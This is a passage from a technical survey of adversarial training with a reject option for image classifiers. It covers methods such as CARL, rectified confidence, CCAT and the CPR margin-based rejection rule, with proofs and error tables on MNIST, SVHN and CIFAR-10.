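A network trained against one of these attacks tended to be weak against the other, so Laidlaw and Feizi chose one at random during training. On MNIST they added a third attack, which replaces the maximum of $z_y$ and $z_a$ in $\ell_{\text{abstain}}$ with their sum. PGD with a fixed step size could jump over a narrow gap, so they shrank the steps as the attack ran. On CIFAR-10 the ten steps of the basic attack shrank from half the budget to about a fifteenth of it. On MNIST the steps also shrank, and the gap-finding attacks ran until the loss converged.

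The results suggest that this combination helped but did not solve the problem. Laidlaw and Feizi's tests included two versions of DeepFool, which they had not used in training. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps to the nearest wrong class. Against one MNIST network trained with the sum loss, DeepFool succeeded on 4.3% of digits, the best attack from training on 3.5%, and the interpolated attack on none. At least one attack succeeded on 4.8%. On CIFAR-10, the most effective single attack on one network fooled it on 30.1% of images, and at least one of the six attacks did so on 35.8%. If each new attack succeeds on some images where the others fail, a seventh might well raise the total further.

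### Learning how far to trust the answer

An extra reject output takes probability away from the classes. A separate score avoids this, but the designer must decide what it should predict. Many detectors predict whether someone has tampered with the input. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that the score should predict whether the classifier's answer is wrong. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models classify more than half of attacked images correctly, so rejecting every image that looks tampered with would discard many correct answers.

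Pang and colleagues start from *true confidence*, their term for the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Ordinary confidence is the probability it gives to the class it picks. The two are equal when the answer is right and can differ greatly when it is wrong. To test how much true confidence would help, Pang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network and set each threshold so that the system still accepted 95% of its right answers. Without rejection, 53.6% of the answers were right. Rejecting by ordinary confidence raised this to 57.2% among the accepted images, and rejecting by true confidence raised it to 88.8%.

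A deployed system does not know the correct class, so it cannot compute true confidence. Pang and colleagues train a second head to estimate it. This is a small two-layer network that reads the same features as the classifier and outputs a number $A(x)$ between 0 and 1. The *rectified confidence* is

$$R(x) = A(x)\, p_{\max}(x),$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the ordinary confidence. A binary cross-entropy loss pulls $R$ towards the true confidence $p_y$. The ideal $A$ is therefore $p_y / p_{\max}$, which is 1 for every right answer. If the network gives 0.7 to a wrong class and 0.2 to the correct one, the ideal $A$ is about 0.29 and the rectified confidence is 0.2.

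Both heads train together on the same attacked images, with two restrictions on the gradients. First, the rejection loss sends no gradient through $p_y$ where $p_y$ serves as its target. Otherwise the network could reduce the loss by moving the target, and the classifier that minimizes the combined loss would no longer be the best classifier. Second, the rejection loss sends no gradient through $p_{\max}$ when the classifier is right, which keeps training from concentrating on easy images. When the classifier is wrong, this gradient does flow and lowers the confidence in the wrong class.

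### What the coupling theorem proves

If the system first rejects every input with an ordinary confidence of 1/2 or less, a second threshold of 1/2 on true confidence separates the remaining right and wrong answers without error. When an answer is right, its true confidence equals its ordinary confidence, which is above 1/2. When it is wrong, the predicted class has more than half of the probability, so the correct class has less than half.

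Pang and colleagues prove that this survives a limited error in the second head. One form of their condition is that $A(x)$ is within $\xi/2$ of its ideal value, for some $\xi$ between 0 and 1. (The other form bounds the ratio of the two.) The first threshold then has to rise from $1/2$ to $1/(2-\xi)$. For a right answer the ideal $A$ is 1, so

$$R(x) \ge \Big(1-\frac{\xi}{2}\Big)p_{\max} > \frac{2-\xi}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2-\xi} = \frac12.$$

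For a wrong answer, $p_y \le 1 - p_{\max}$, so

$$R(x) \le p_y + \frac{\xi}{2}\,p_{\max} \le 1 - \Big(1-\frac{\xi}{2}\Big)p_{\max} < \frac12.$$

With $\xi = 0.2$, the second head may be off by 0.1 and the confidence has to exceed 0.56. With $\xi = 0.5$, it may be off by 0.25, but the confidence has to exceed 0.67.

The theorem holds for any input, including an attacked one, provided that the second head is accurate at that input. Nobody can check this without knowing the correct class, and an attacker who knows about the second head will look for inputs where it is wrong. The theorem therefore replaces the problem of making a classifier robust with the problem of making an estimate of its reliability robust, and it gives no reason to think that an attacker cannot break both the classifier and the estimate.

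Pang and colleagues argue that the new problem may be easier. Dividing the possible values of $A$ into $2/\xi$ intervals and predicting only the right interval turns the estimate into a classification task. For $\xi = 0.1$ this gives 20 classes, and by comparison with typical accuracies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they guess that 70% to 90% of test inputs might meet the condition. The analogy is rough, and the figures come from accuracy without an attack. Under attack, the second head would have to solve the 20-class task robustly, and nobody can do robust classification well even with the ten classes of CIFAR-10. A larger $\xi$ reduces the number of intervals but raises the confidence threshold, and attacked images often have low confidence.

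Pang and colleagues report that only about half of the attacked images in one of their tests had the guarantee. Using two thresholds also makes it hard to control how many right answers the system rejects. In most of their experiments they drop the first threshold and reject by rectified confidence alone, so the theorem does not directly apply to those results. The benefit in those experiments was small. Against a ten-step PGD attack, 58.4% of the accepted answers were right, about a point more than with ordinary confidence. Rejecting by $A$ alone gave 57.0%. True confidence would allow 88.8%, so the second head has learned very little of what it was supposed to learn, at least on attacked images.

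### One detector per class

According to Laidlaw and Feizi, *GAT* (short for generative adversarial training), by Yin, Kolouri and Rohde (2020), starts with a trained classifier and adds a separate detector network for each class. When the classifier labels an image "3", the detector for 3 checks whether it looks like a genuine 3, and the system rejects the image if it doesn't.

Each detector learns to tell clean images of its own class from images of other classes that an attack has perturbed to look like it. This task is narrower than recognizing tampering in general. The attack is also part of the detector's training, which was not true of most earlier detectors attached to finished classifiers. However, a slightly perturbed image of a 3 that the classifier still classifies correctly belongs to neither group. The detector isn't trained on such images, so the system may well reject them.

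Like the early attached detectors, this method does not improve the classifier, and it needs more computation as the number of classes grows. Laidlaw and Feizi report that on MNIST it did worse than plain adversarial training against an attacker who knew about the detectors, though they were proposing a competing method.

### A separate rejection function

*ATRO*, by Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, goes back to training both parts together. For two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, it uses a classifier $h(x)$, whose sign is the answer, and a rejection function $r(x)$, with rejection when $r(x) \le 0$. The surrogate for its error, with the fixed penalty $c$ for a rejection, is a maximum of hinge losses, which in its standard form is

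$$\max\Big\{1 + \tfrac12\big(r(x) - y\,h(x)\big),\;\; c\Big(1 - \frac{r(x)}{1-2c}\Big),\;\; 0\Big\}.$$

This loss is never below the error it replaces. If the system accepts a wrong answer, $r$ is positive and $y\,h$ is zero or negative, so the first expression is above 1. If the system rejects, $r$ is zero or negative, so the second expression is at least $c$. With $c = 0.2$ and a wrong answer at $y\,h = -1$, the loss is 2 if $r = 1$ and 1 if $r = -1$.

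Adversarial training then minimizes the highest value of this loss within the budget. The attacker can raise the loss either by getting a wrong answer accepted or by making the system reject. When both functions are linear, $h(x) = w \cdot x$ and $r(x) = u \cdot x$, training needs no PGD. An ℓ∞ attacker can raise the first expression by up to $\tfrac12\varepsilon\|u - y\,w\|_1$ and lower $r$ by up to $\varepsilon\|u\|_1$, so the worst loss is the larger of the two resulting expressions, or zero if both are negative. This exact calculation doesn't work for a deep network, so the attack has to search, as it does for CARL. In Pang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, *ATRO* did much worse than the other jointly trained methods.

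### Whether a surrogate leads to the right classifier

A low surrogate loss is useful only if it implies a low error. A surrogate is *calibrated* when minimizing it also minimizes the true error, given enough data and a suitable set of classifiers. CARL's sum loss can fail to be calibrated even without an attacker. In one example, an image belongs to one of two classes with probability 0.6 and to the other with probability 0.4, the budget is zero, there is no gradient penalty and $\lambda = 2$. The error that CARL is meant to reduce counts 1 for a rejection and $1 + \lambda = 3$ for an accepted wrong answer. Answering with the likelier class has an expected error of $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$, so it is better to reject, which has an error of 1. Yet the probabilities that minimize the surrogate are 0.43 for the likelier class, 0.25 for the other and 0.32 for rejection, so the network answers. An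 operator who knew about this problem could correct for it by rejecting at a lower value of $p_a$.

Shah and colleagues worked out what a surrogate loss must satisfy to be calibrated under attack, for two-class linear classifiers. Their classifier computes one score $f(x)$ and rejects the input when $|f(x)|$ is at most a threshold $\rho$. The attacker can shift the score by up to $\gamma$. They show that no convex surrogate, the kind of loss that is easiest to minimize, is calibrated in this setting.

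A short calculation makes this plausible. Suppose $\rho > \gamma$ and the positive class has probability $q$. If the score is within $\rho - \gamma$ of zero, the system rejects whatever the attacker does, and the expected penalty is the rejection penalty $d$. If the score is above $\rho + \gamma$, the attacker cannot change the answer, and the expected penalty is $1 - q$. In the band between, the attacker can force a rejection when the answer is right and let the answer stand when it is wrong, so the expected penalty is $(1-q) + qd$. This is always worse than the penalty for a score above $\rho + \gamma$, so a good classifier never puts a score in the band. But the score that minimizes a convex surrogate is zero when $q = 1/2$ and moves away from zero continuously as $q$ grows. If it ever exceeds $\rho + \gamma$, it must first pass through the band, so for some values of $q$ minimizing the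 surrogate puts the score there.

For classifiers without a reject option, researchers had found calibrated surrogates by using nonconvex losses whose expected value has a single peak in the middle, which drives scores away from the boundary. Shah and colleagues show that this does not work with rejection either, because a classifier that should sometimes reject needs an expected loss with a low point in the middle. They propose two losses, the shifted double ramp and the shifted double sigmoid, which follow the true penalty's drop from 1 to $d$ to 0 in two smooth steps and move it outwards by $\gamma$. They give numerical evidence that these losses are calibrated and test them on synthetic data.

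Their theorems do not cover *ATRO*, whose rejection function is separate from its classifier, or any of the deep networks above. Still, *ATRO*'s loss is convex in $h$ and $r$, and neither CARL's losses nor the three-term loss has been proved calibrated under attack. When one of these methods performs badly, the cause could be a weak attack in training, too small a network or a surrogate loss whose minimizer does not minimize the true loss, and the published error rates are not enough to identify which.

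## Training targets that change with the size of the perturbation

Two methods, unlike CARL and the three-term loss, account for how far the attack has moved each training image. In confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), the target probability for the correct class falls as the perturbation grows. In stratified adversarial training with rejection (SATR), the network learns to classify small perturbations correctly and may reject larger ones.

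### A target that fades towards uniform

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training and Detection*, use a classifier with no extra output and reject an input when its highest class probability is below a threshold. Since an ordinary network can be confidently wrong, they change the labels of the attacked training images. For an image of class $y$ with perturbation $\delta$, and $K$ classes in total, the target is

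$$\tilde y = \lambda(\delta)\,\text{one-hot}(y) + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \Big(1-\min\Big\{1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\Big\}\Big)^{\rho}.$$

Here one-hot$(y)$ is the label with all the probability on the correct class. A clean image has $\lambda = 1$ and keeps that label. At the edge of the budget, $\lambda = 0$ and the target is uniform, so with ten classes each gets 10%. The exponent $\rho$ sets how quickly the target becomes uniform as the perturbation grows, and Stutz and colleagues use $\rho = 10$. As $\rho$ approaches zero, the method becomes adversarial training, with full weight on the correct class everywhere inside the budget. As $\rho$ approaches infinity, even the smallest perturbation gets a uniform target.

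Half of each training batch is clean and half is attacked, and the loss is cross-entropy against the target. The attack searches for the perturbation that gives some wrong class the highest probability, since a confident error would get past the threshold. When Chen and colleagues trained their own CCAT networks, they ran this attack for 40 steps, starting from either the clean image or a random perturbation. The attack uses backtracking, keeping a step only if it helps and otherwise trying a smaller one.

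Stutz and colleagues use clean held-out images to choose a threshold at which the system accepts 99% of those it classifies correctly. On SVHN this threshold is about 0.6. The procedure requires no attacked images, but it doesn't test what happens to slightly perturbed images.

### Why low confidence might extend past the budget

Adversarial training does not constrain a network's output outside the budget, and the network can be confidently wrong just beyond it. Stutz and colleagues argue that a uniform output is easier to extrapolate than a confident one. A network that is already uncertain at the edge of the budget can stay uncertain beyond it, whereas one that is still confident in the correct class cannot sensibly remain so forever, because moving further in the same direction may lead to images of other classes. They expected uncertainty at the edge to help against larger perturbations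 and against attacks that measure distance in another norm, which also leave the region covered in training.

This argument relies on how networks tend to extrapolate, which the training loss doesn't enforce. Chen and colleagues tested it with the backtracking attack from the CCAT paper, measuring the share of images on which the attack failed, with no penalty for rejecting perturbed images. On MNIST, this share fell only from 88.5% to 85.3% when they raised the perturbation budget from 0.3 to 0.4. When they doubled the budget from 8/255 to 16/255, it fell from 64.1% to 62.3% on SVHN and from 43.7% to 38.2% on CIFAR-10. So low confidence seemed to carry over to larger perturbations, but under a stronger attack at the larger budgets, the share was only 75.5% on MNIST and less than 10% on the other two datasets.

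The MNIST figure is still impressive, since the four other existing methods in the comparison all scored zero at 0.4. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) describes CCAT as reliably rejecting large perturbations, which is roughly right for MNIST but wrong for the two colour image datasets.

### What the fading target does for clean images

Stutz and colleagues use a problem with only two possible inputs to show that CCAT also has an advantage on clean images. One input is always class A and the other always class B, and they are exactly $\varepsilon$ apart, so an attacker can turn either into the other. Suppose class A makes up a share $p > 1/2$ of the data, and the attack in training always turns each input into the other.

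At B's location, the network then gets clean examples of B with weight $1-p$ and attacked examples of A with weight $p$. Adversarial training labels the attacked examples A, so the network predicts A there and misclassifies every B, even without an attack. CCAT gives the attacked examples a uniform target, which adds equally to both classes, so the network predicts B. With $p = 0.7$, the best network under CCAT gives A a probability of 0.85 at its own location and B 0.65. Both predictions are correct, but the network loses a good deal of confidence on B, the rarer class. With $p = 0.9$, B's probability would be 0.55, and an operator using a threshold of 0.6 would have to lower it to keep accepting clean examples of B.

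If the inputs are closer together, $\lambda$ is above zero and the attacked examples of A count partly as A. B still outweighs A at B's own location as long as $\lambda < (1-p)/p$. For $p = 0.7$, this requires the inputs to be more than about $0.08\varepsilon$ apart with $\rho = 10$, and more than about $0.57\varepsilon$ apart with $\rho = 1$. A target that fades quickly therefore protects clean accuracy even when images of different classes are very close.

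Real networks show some of this benefit. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Chen and colleagues, CCAT accepted 90.9% of clean images and classified 93.2% of those correctly. An adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold accepted 87.0% and classified 90.6% of those correctly.

### How small a change leads to rejection

The disadvantage of a quickly fading target is that it teaches the network to be unsure about perturbations it could easily classify. On MNIST, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $\rho = 10$, a perturbation of 0.02 leaves a weight of

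$$\lambda = \Big(1-\frac{0.02}{0.3}\Big)^{10} \approx 0.50$$

on the correct class. Adding that class's share of the uniform part gives a target probability of 0.55. If the threshold is above that, a network that fits its targets perfectly will reject the image.

The table lists the targets next to the robust error with rejection that Chen and colleagues measured for CCAT on MNIST, with a test budget of 0.3. Rejecting an input counts as an error if its perturbation is no larger than the size in the first column.

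| Perturbation size | Weight λ | Target for the correct class | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 16.8% |
| 0.003 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17.2% |
| 0.015 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 92.6% |
| 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 100% |

The error rises sharply over the same range in which the target drops from 0.91 to 0.41. This makes it much less surprising that, in the test with a budget of 0.4, CCAT rejected at least one perturbation of at most 0.02 for 99.3% of digits. The rejections result mostly from the training target. The search method probably adds to them, since the tester looks for the perturbation with the lowest confidence, while the attack in training looks for confident errors.

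On colour images, the effect starts with perturbations smaller than one colour step, the smallest change that an image file can record. With a budget of 8/255, changing pixels by one step (1/255) reduces $\lambda$ to 0.26 and the target to 0.34. Chen and colleagues measured an error of 100% on both SVHN and CIFAR-10, even though they counted rejection as an error only for perturbations up to 0.4/255. On these data sets they set the threshold to reject 5% of correctly classified clean images, compared with 1% in the CCAT paper, so the original threshold might have given a somewhat lower error.

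Even users whose tolerance for such rejections matches CCAT's own targets would do far better with an adversarially trained network that never rejects, if they expect an attacker behind every input. CCAT's weight $\lambda$ has the same form as the ramp rejection loss, with $\rho$ in place of $t$, so its natural user is one whose loss from rejection falls as steeply as the target does. If we join the published points of the MNIST error curve with straight lines and set $t = 10$, CCAT's total robust loss is about 0.77, compared with 0.15 for the adversarially trained network in the same tests.

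Changing the settings would help, but it would have drawbacks. A lower threshold would accept more of the slightly perturbed images, but an attacker would then need less confidence in a wrong class to get it accepted. With $\rho = 1$, the target would be 0.94 at a perturbation size of 0.02 and would not fall to 0.55 until 0.15, half the budget. But the network would then have to classify quite large perturbations correctly, which is the difficult task that CCAT was meant to avoid.

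### Two radii in place of a fading target

To address this problem, Chen and colleagues proposed SATR in a 2021 workshop paper. They designed its loss functions around their robust error with rejection. They reported that, under strong adaptive attacks on image classifiers, SATR was significantly more robust than adversarial training with a confidence threshold and than one recent method with rejection. Their 2023 paper compared a newer method with five others, including CCAT but not SATR.

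*Boosting Adversarial Robustness Using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2021) similarly aims to classify weak attacks correctly and reject strong ones that the classifier would probably get wrong. It makes one layer of the network random. Adversarial training makes the features in that layer follow a fixed distribution, and the system samples these features for each input and rejects the input if the resulting confidence is low. The method relies on confidence to separate weak attacks from strong ones, whereas the robust error with rejection suggests training for the two ranges of perturbation directly.

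The following objective is an illustration of how one could do that, and is not SATR's published loss. It uses a network with an extra reject output, whose probability is $p_a$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\alpha\varepsilon} -\log p_y(x+\delta) \;+\; \mu \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} -\log\big(p_y(x+\delta)+p_a(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is cross-entropy on the worst perturbation within the inner radius $\alpha\varepsilon$, where the model must predict the correct class. The second is CARL's sum loss on the worst perturbation within the full budget, where the model may also reject the input. The weight $\mu$ scales the second term.

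A low value of this objective implies a low robust error with rejection at $\alpha$. If the system rejects or misclassifies an image somewhere within the inner radius, the correct class has at most half the probability there, so the first term is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the system accepts a wrong answer anywhere in the budget, that answer is at least as probable as the correct class and as rejection. The two acceptable outputs together then have at most two thirds of the probability, so the second term is at least $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$. With $\mu = 1$, every failure therefore adds at least 0.41, and an average loss of 0.04 would limit the error to about 10%. This assumes that the attack finds the worst perturbations, which PGD does not guarantee.

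The parameter $\alpha$ determines how far from each clean image the network is trained to keep giving the correct class. At $\alpha = 0$, the first term is cross-entropy on the clean image, and the objective is the same as CARL's without the gradient penalty. At $\alpha = 1$, the first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second term can never exceed the first, since adding $p_a$ only lowers the loss, so the network gains nothing from rejecting. With $\alpha = 0.1$ on MNIST, the network should be fully confident in the correct class up to 0.03, where CCAT's target confidence is only 0.41. Beyond 0.03, the two-radius objective treats a correct answer and a rejection equally, while CCAT pushes the network towards uncertainty even when it could have classified the image.

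This method requires a second attack on every training image. The outer search also has to find errors that the system accepts. Gradient masking, which caused difficulties for Laidlaw and Feizi, could well be a problem here too.

A fixed $\alpha$ corresponds to a step rejection loss. For a rejection loss that changes gradually with perturbation size, one could draw a new $\alpha$ for each batch, because the total robust loss is a weighted average over $\alpha$ of the robust error with rejection. For a linear ramp, one would draw $\alpha$ uniformly between 0 and 1.

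### Where the two terms conflict

Suppose a perturbed image lies within $\alpha\varepsilon$ of a clean image of a 3 and within $\varepsilon$ of a clean image of an 8. The first term, applied to the 3, requires the perturbed image to be classified as "3", while the second term, applied to the 8, allows only "8" or rejection. No selective classifier can satisfy both requirements, and this conflict occurs whenever the two clean images are at most $(1+\alpha)\varepsilon$ apart.

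If they are further apart than that but no more than $2\varepsilon$, only the outer regions overlap, and the system can reject everything in the overlap. A classifier without a reject option needs a separation of more than $2\varepsilon$. On MNIST with a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.3$, rejection therefore reduces the separation needed from 0.6 to 0.33 at $\alpha = 0.1$, but only to 0.45 at $\alpha = 0.5$, so most of the benefit comes from keeping the inner radius small.

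Chen and colleagues use such a pair to prove that some errors are unavoidable. Their two points have different labels and are $\alpha\varepsilon/2$ apart, so each lies within the other's inner radius, and any system must fail on at least one of them.

When a conflict occurs, $\mu$ determines how the probability is split. The sum of the two terms at the disputed image is lowest when "3" has probability $1/(1+\mu)$ and the remainder goes to rejection or "8". With $\mu = 1$, the split is even. With $\mu = 2$, "3" gets only a third, and the network may well reject an image that is very close to a clean 3. With $\mu = 0.5$, "3" gets two thirds, and the attacker can turn the 8 into an accepted 3.

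Exact conflicts of this kind should be rare in the usual data sets. Two CIFAR-10 photographs are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other only if every colour value in one is within 16 steps of the corresponding value in the other. Two MNIST digits of different classes nearly always have some pixel that is ink in one and blank in the other, which puts them almost 1 apart.

A real network can still run into the problem at larger separations, because it has to learn one set of weights for all images. Training it to keep answering "3" for slightly larger perturbations of a 3 can also make it accept some perturbed 8s as 3s when it should reject them, and training it to reject those 8s can make it reject slightly altered 3s. The boundary between accepting and rejecting would have to follow the inner radius around every training image and every new one. A network trained this way is also tied to one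 choice of $\alpha$ or one distribution over it, so users with different rejection losses might need different networks. Chen and colleagues (2023) instead trained the base classifier without using any rejection loss, and they list this independence among the advantages of their method.

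## Rejecting inputs near the decision boundary

The 2023 method adds the test from Laidlaw and Feizi's simpler method to a robust base classifier, without training a detector. It rejects an input if the predicted class changes anywhere within a small radius of the input. Adversarial training pushes the decision boundary away from clean images, so most of them should pass the test.

### The margin baseline

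Laidlaw and Feizi analyse this rule as the baseline for CARL. They define an input's margin as its distance from the nearest point where the base classifier predicts a different class, and they reject every input whose margin is at most a threshold $\tau$. Their analysis uses a signed margin, which is positive if the base classifier is right and negative if it is wrong. For example, a signed margin of −0.05 means the prediction is wrong and a change of 0.05 to the input could alter it.

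Let $F(r)$ be the share of clean images with a signed margin of at most $r$. For a positive $r$, this is the base classifier's robust error at radius $r$. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that

$$\text{clean error} = F(\tau), \qquad\qquad \text{accepted adversarial errors} \le F(\varepsilon - \tau).$$

The clean error counts both rejections and wrong answers on clean images. The second quantity is the share of images for which an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can get a wrong answer accepted.

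The first part follows almost directly from the definitions, since a clean image fails if the base classifier gets it wrong or if its margin is at most $\tau$, and these are exactly the images with a signed margin of at most $\tau$. For the second part, Laidlaw and Feizi show that moving an input by some distance changes its signed margin by at most that distance. The system accepts a wrong answer only where the signed margin is below $-\tau$. The attacker can lower the signed margin by at most $\varepsilon$, so the original image's signed margin must have been below $\varepsilon - \tau$.

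To get numbers from the theorem, Laidlaw and Feizi attacked their base classifiers at several radii and fitted a normal distribution to the signed margins. The mean was 0.887 on MNIST (standard deviation 0.427) and 0.0298 on CIFAR-10 (standard deviation 0.0406). The table compares values from these fits with the error rates they measured when the system used PGD to search for the boundary.

| Data and threshold τ | Clean error, from the curve | Clean error, measured | Accepted adversarial errors, bound from the curve | Accepted adversarial errors, measured |
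|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 | 1.9% | 1.6% | 8.5% | 8.0% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.5% | 7.9% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0 | 23.1% | 22.9% | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 36.4% | 37.1% | 36.4% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 51.5% | 50.3% | 23.1% | 11.7% |

The clean errors agree to within about a point. The measured adversarial errors are well below the bound at the larger thresholds. One possible reason is that an attacker has to get more than $\tau$ past the boundary, and the region of the wrong class may be too narrow for that. Another is that the attack was too weak, since Laidlaw and Feizi tried only one on this system.

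On CIFAR-10, a threshold of 4/255 reduced accepted adversarial errors by about 22 points and raised the clean error by 14. The system rejected 30.1% of clean images, and the base classifier would have classified nearly half of those correctly.

### A bound that covers rejected perturbations

Chen and colleagues extended the analysis to their robust error with rejection at $\alpha$. They write the rejection radius as $\delta\varepsilon$, where $\delta$ is now a fraction between 0 and 1 and no longer a perturbation. Let $f^*$ be the base classifier, $R_r(f^*)$ its robust error at radius $r$, and $f_\delta$ the selective classifier that rejects every input within $\delta\varepsilon$ of the boundary of $f^*$. For two classes, they prove that

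$$R^{\mathrm{rej}}_\varepsilon(f_\delta,\alpha) \le R_{\varepsilon'}(f^*), \qquad \varepsilon' = \max\{(\alpha+\delta)\varepsilon,\ (1-\delta)\varepsilon\}.$$

The proof shows that whenever $f_\delta$ fails on an image, $f^*$ gives a wrong answer somewhere within $\varepsilon'$ of that image. There are two ways for $f_\delta$ to fail.

In one, the attacker finds a perturbed image $x'$, within $\alpha\varepsilon$ of the clean image $x$, that $f_\delta$ rejects or misclassifies. If $f_\delta$ rejects $x'$, then $f^*$ predicts different classes for $x'$ and some point within $\delta\varepsilon$ of it. At least one of these predictions is wrong, and both points are within $(\alpha+\delta)\varepsilon$ of $x$. If $f_\delta$ misclassifies $x'$, then so does $f^*$.

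In the other, the attacker finds an image $x''$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ for which $f_\delta$ accepts a wrong answer. Since $f_\delta$ accepted $x''$, every point within $\delta\varepsilon$ of it has the same wrong class. Now go back from $x''$ towards $x$ along a straight line, covering a fraction $\delta$ of the way, to the point

$$z = \delta x + (1-\delta)x''.$$

This point is at most $\delta\varepsilon$ from $x''$, so $f^*$ misclassifies it too. It is also at most $(1-\delta)\varepsilon$ from $x$, which completes the proof. Neither half of the proof assumes there are only two classes, so the bound also holds for ten.

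At $\alpha = 0$, the two radii are $\delta\varepsilon$ and $(1-\delta)\varepsilon$, the same as $\tau$ and $\varepsilon-\tau$ in Laidlaw and Feizi's theorem. Increasing $\alpha$ increases only the first radius. The bound therefore guarantees that $f_\delta$ does at least as well as $f^*$ when $\alpha$ is below $1-\delta$. Above that value, $f_\delta$ may do worse because it rejects some fairly large perturbations that $f^*$ classifies correctly.

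For a given $\alpha$, the bound is lowest when the two radii are equal, at $\delta = (1-\alpha)/2$. The base classifier then needs to be robust only up to $(1+\alpha)\varepsilon/2$. Tramèr had already proved the case $\alpha = 0$, $\delta = 1/2$, in which a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ gives a selective classifier robust with detection at $\varepsilon$. He points out that the selective classifier's clean accuracy is only the base classifier's robust accuracy, because the selective classifier rejects every clean image too close to the boundary.

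Chen and colleagues also show that the bound is tight, meaning that on some data no selective classifier can have a lower error. In their example, however, $f^*$ misclassifies a clean point and has the same robust error at every radius up to $\varepsilon$, so this doesn't show whether the bound would still hold with a smaller $\varepsilon'$.

The earlier conflict between a 3 and an 8 shows that the bound's radius can't be reduced for the best choice of $\delta$. If two clean images of different classes are exactly $(1+\alpha)\varepsilon$ apart, every selective classifier fails on at least one of them. But a base classifier with its boundary halfway between them makes no errors at any radius below $(1+\alpha)\varepsilon/2$, so a bound with a smaller radius would wrongly give an error of zero.

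### When every image is at least 3ε/4 from the boundary

Chen and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a base classifier that gets every clean image right and has no clean image closer than $3\varepsilon/4$ to its boundary. They set $\delta = 1/4$, so the system rejects inputs within $\varepsilon/4$ of the boundary. A perturbation smaller than $\varepsilon/2$ leaves an image more than $\varepsilon/4$ from the boundary, so the system accepts it and returns the right class. A larger perturbation, up to size $\varepsilon$, may move the image across the boundary, but at most $\varepsilon/4$ past it, where the system rejects the image. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the system would classify changes of up to 0.15 per pixel correctly, and would either classify larger ones correctly or reject them.

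The robust error with rejection is therefore zero for every $\alpha$ up to 1/2, and so is the total robust loss under any step loss that stops at or before $\varepsilon/2$. Without the reject option, an attacker could fool the base classifier on every image with a margin between $3\varepsilon/4$ and $\varepsilon$.

The rule does worse than the base classifier on images with margins slightly above $\varepsilon$. If an image is $1.1\varepsilon$ from the boundary, the base classifier classifies it correctly under every allowed perturbation, but the selective classifier rejects some perturbations of size $0.85\varepsilon$ and above. Under the linear ramp loss, this raises the loss from 0 to 0.15. For an image at $0.9\varepsilon$, the rule lowers the loss from 1 to 0.35.

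If margins are spread evenly within each band, the reject option lowers this loss by an average of 0.625 for images with margins between $0.75\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and raises it by an average of 0.125 for images with margins between $\varepsilon$ and $1.25\varepsilon$. It therefore raises the total loss only if the second group is more than five times as large as the first.

### The CPR algorithm

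Computing the exact distance to the boundary of a deep network is impractical, so Chen and colleagues use PGD to look for a change of class. They call the method consistent prediction-based rejection, or CPR. For an input $x$, it works as follows:

1. Run the base network on $x$ and record the predicted class $y$.
2. Starting from $x$, take $m$ PGD steps that raise the cross-entropy loss for class $y$. After each step, clip the result so that it stays within the rejection radius of $x$.
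3. Run the base network on the final point.
4. Reject $x$ if the class has changed. Otherwise, return $y$.

The search takes the same steps as an attack during adversarial training, except that it moves away from the predicted class, because a deployed system doesn't know the correct one. It has no random starting point, so the same image always gets the same decision. An attacker therefore gains nothing by submitting an image repeatedly, but can predict exactly what the search will do.

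Any robust classifier can serve as the base. Chen and colleagues used ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, a variant whose loss has one term for correct predictions and another for stable ones. They chose the radius so that CPR would reject a preset share of correctly classified clean images. The table gives their settings and what the theorem would imply if the search were perfect.

| | MNIST | SVHN and CIFAR-10 |
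|---|---|---|
| Budget ε | 0.3 | 8/255 (0.031) |
| Rejection radius | 0.1 | 0.0055 (1.4/255) |
| δ | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| PGD steps and step size | 20 steps of 0.01 | 10 steps of 0.001 |
| Radius ε′ at α = 0 | 0.2 | 6.6/255 |
| Largest α with the same ε′ | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| α at which ε′ reaches ε | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Radius ε′ at α = 1 | 0.4 | 9.4/255 |

On CIFAR-10, the rule would make an attack with a budget of 8/255 no more harmful than a 6.6/255 attack on the base classifier, for every $\alpha$ up to 0.65. A radius of 4/255 would lower the equivalent budget from 6.6/255 to 4/255 at $\alpha = 0$, but Laidlaw and Feizi's system rejected 30.1% of clean images with a radius of that size.

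MNIST shows how much the distribution of margins matters. An attacker could fool Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained network on about 15% of digits at 0.3 and on all of them at 0.4, so most margins must lie between those two values. The normal curve for Laidlaw and Feizi's MNIST network would put only about 13% of margins below 0.4. The networks differ, but it seems unwise to extend such a curve past the training budget. With a rejection radius of 0.1, an attacker can get nearly every digit rejected with a perturbation between 0.2 and 0.3. These rejections add no loss under a step loss that ends at 0.03. Under a linear ramp, the loss they add outweighs the benefit of the reject option, and CPR scores worse there than the same network without that option.

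The main practical drawback is the amount of computation per input. The search takes $m$ forward and backward passes, and predicting the classes of the input and the final point takes two more forward passes. The total is 22 passes per image on CIFAR-10 and 42 on MNIST, compared with one for the base classifier.

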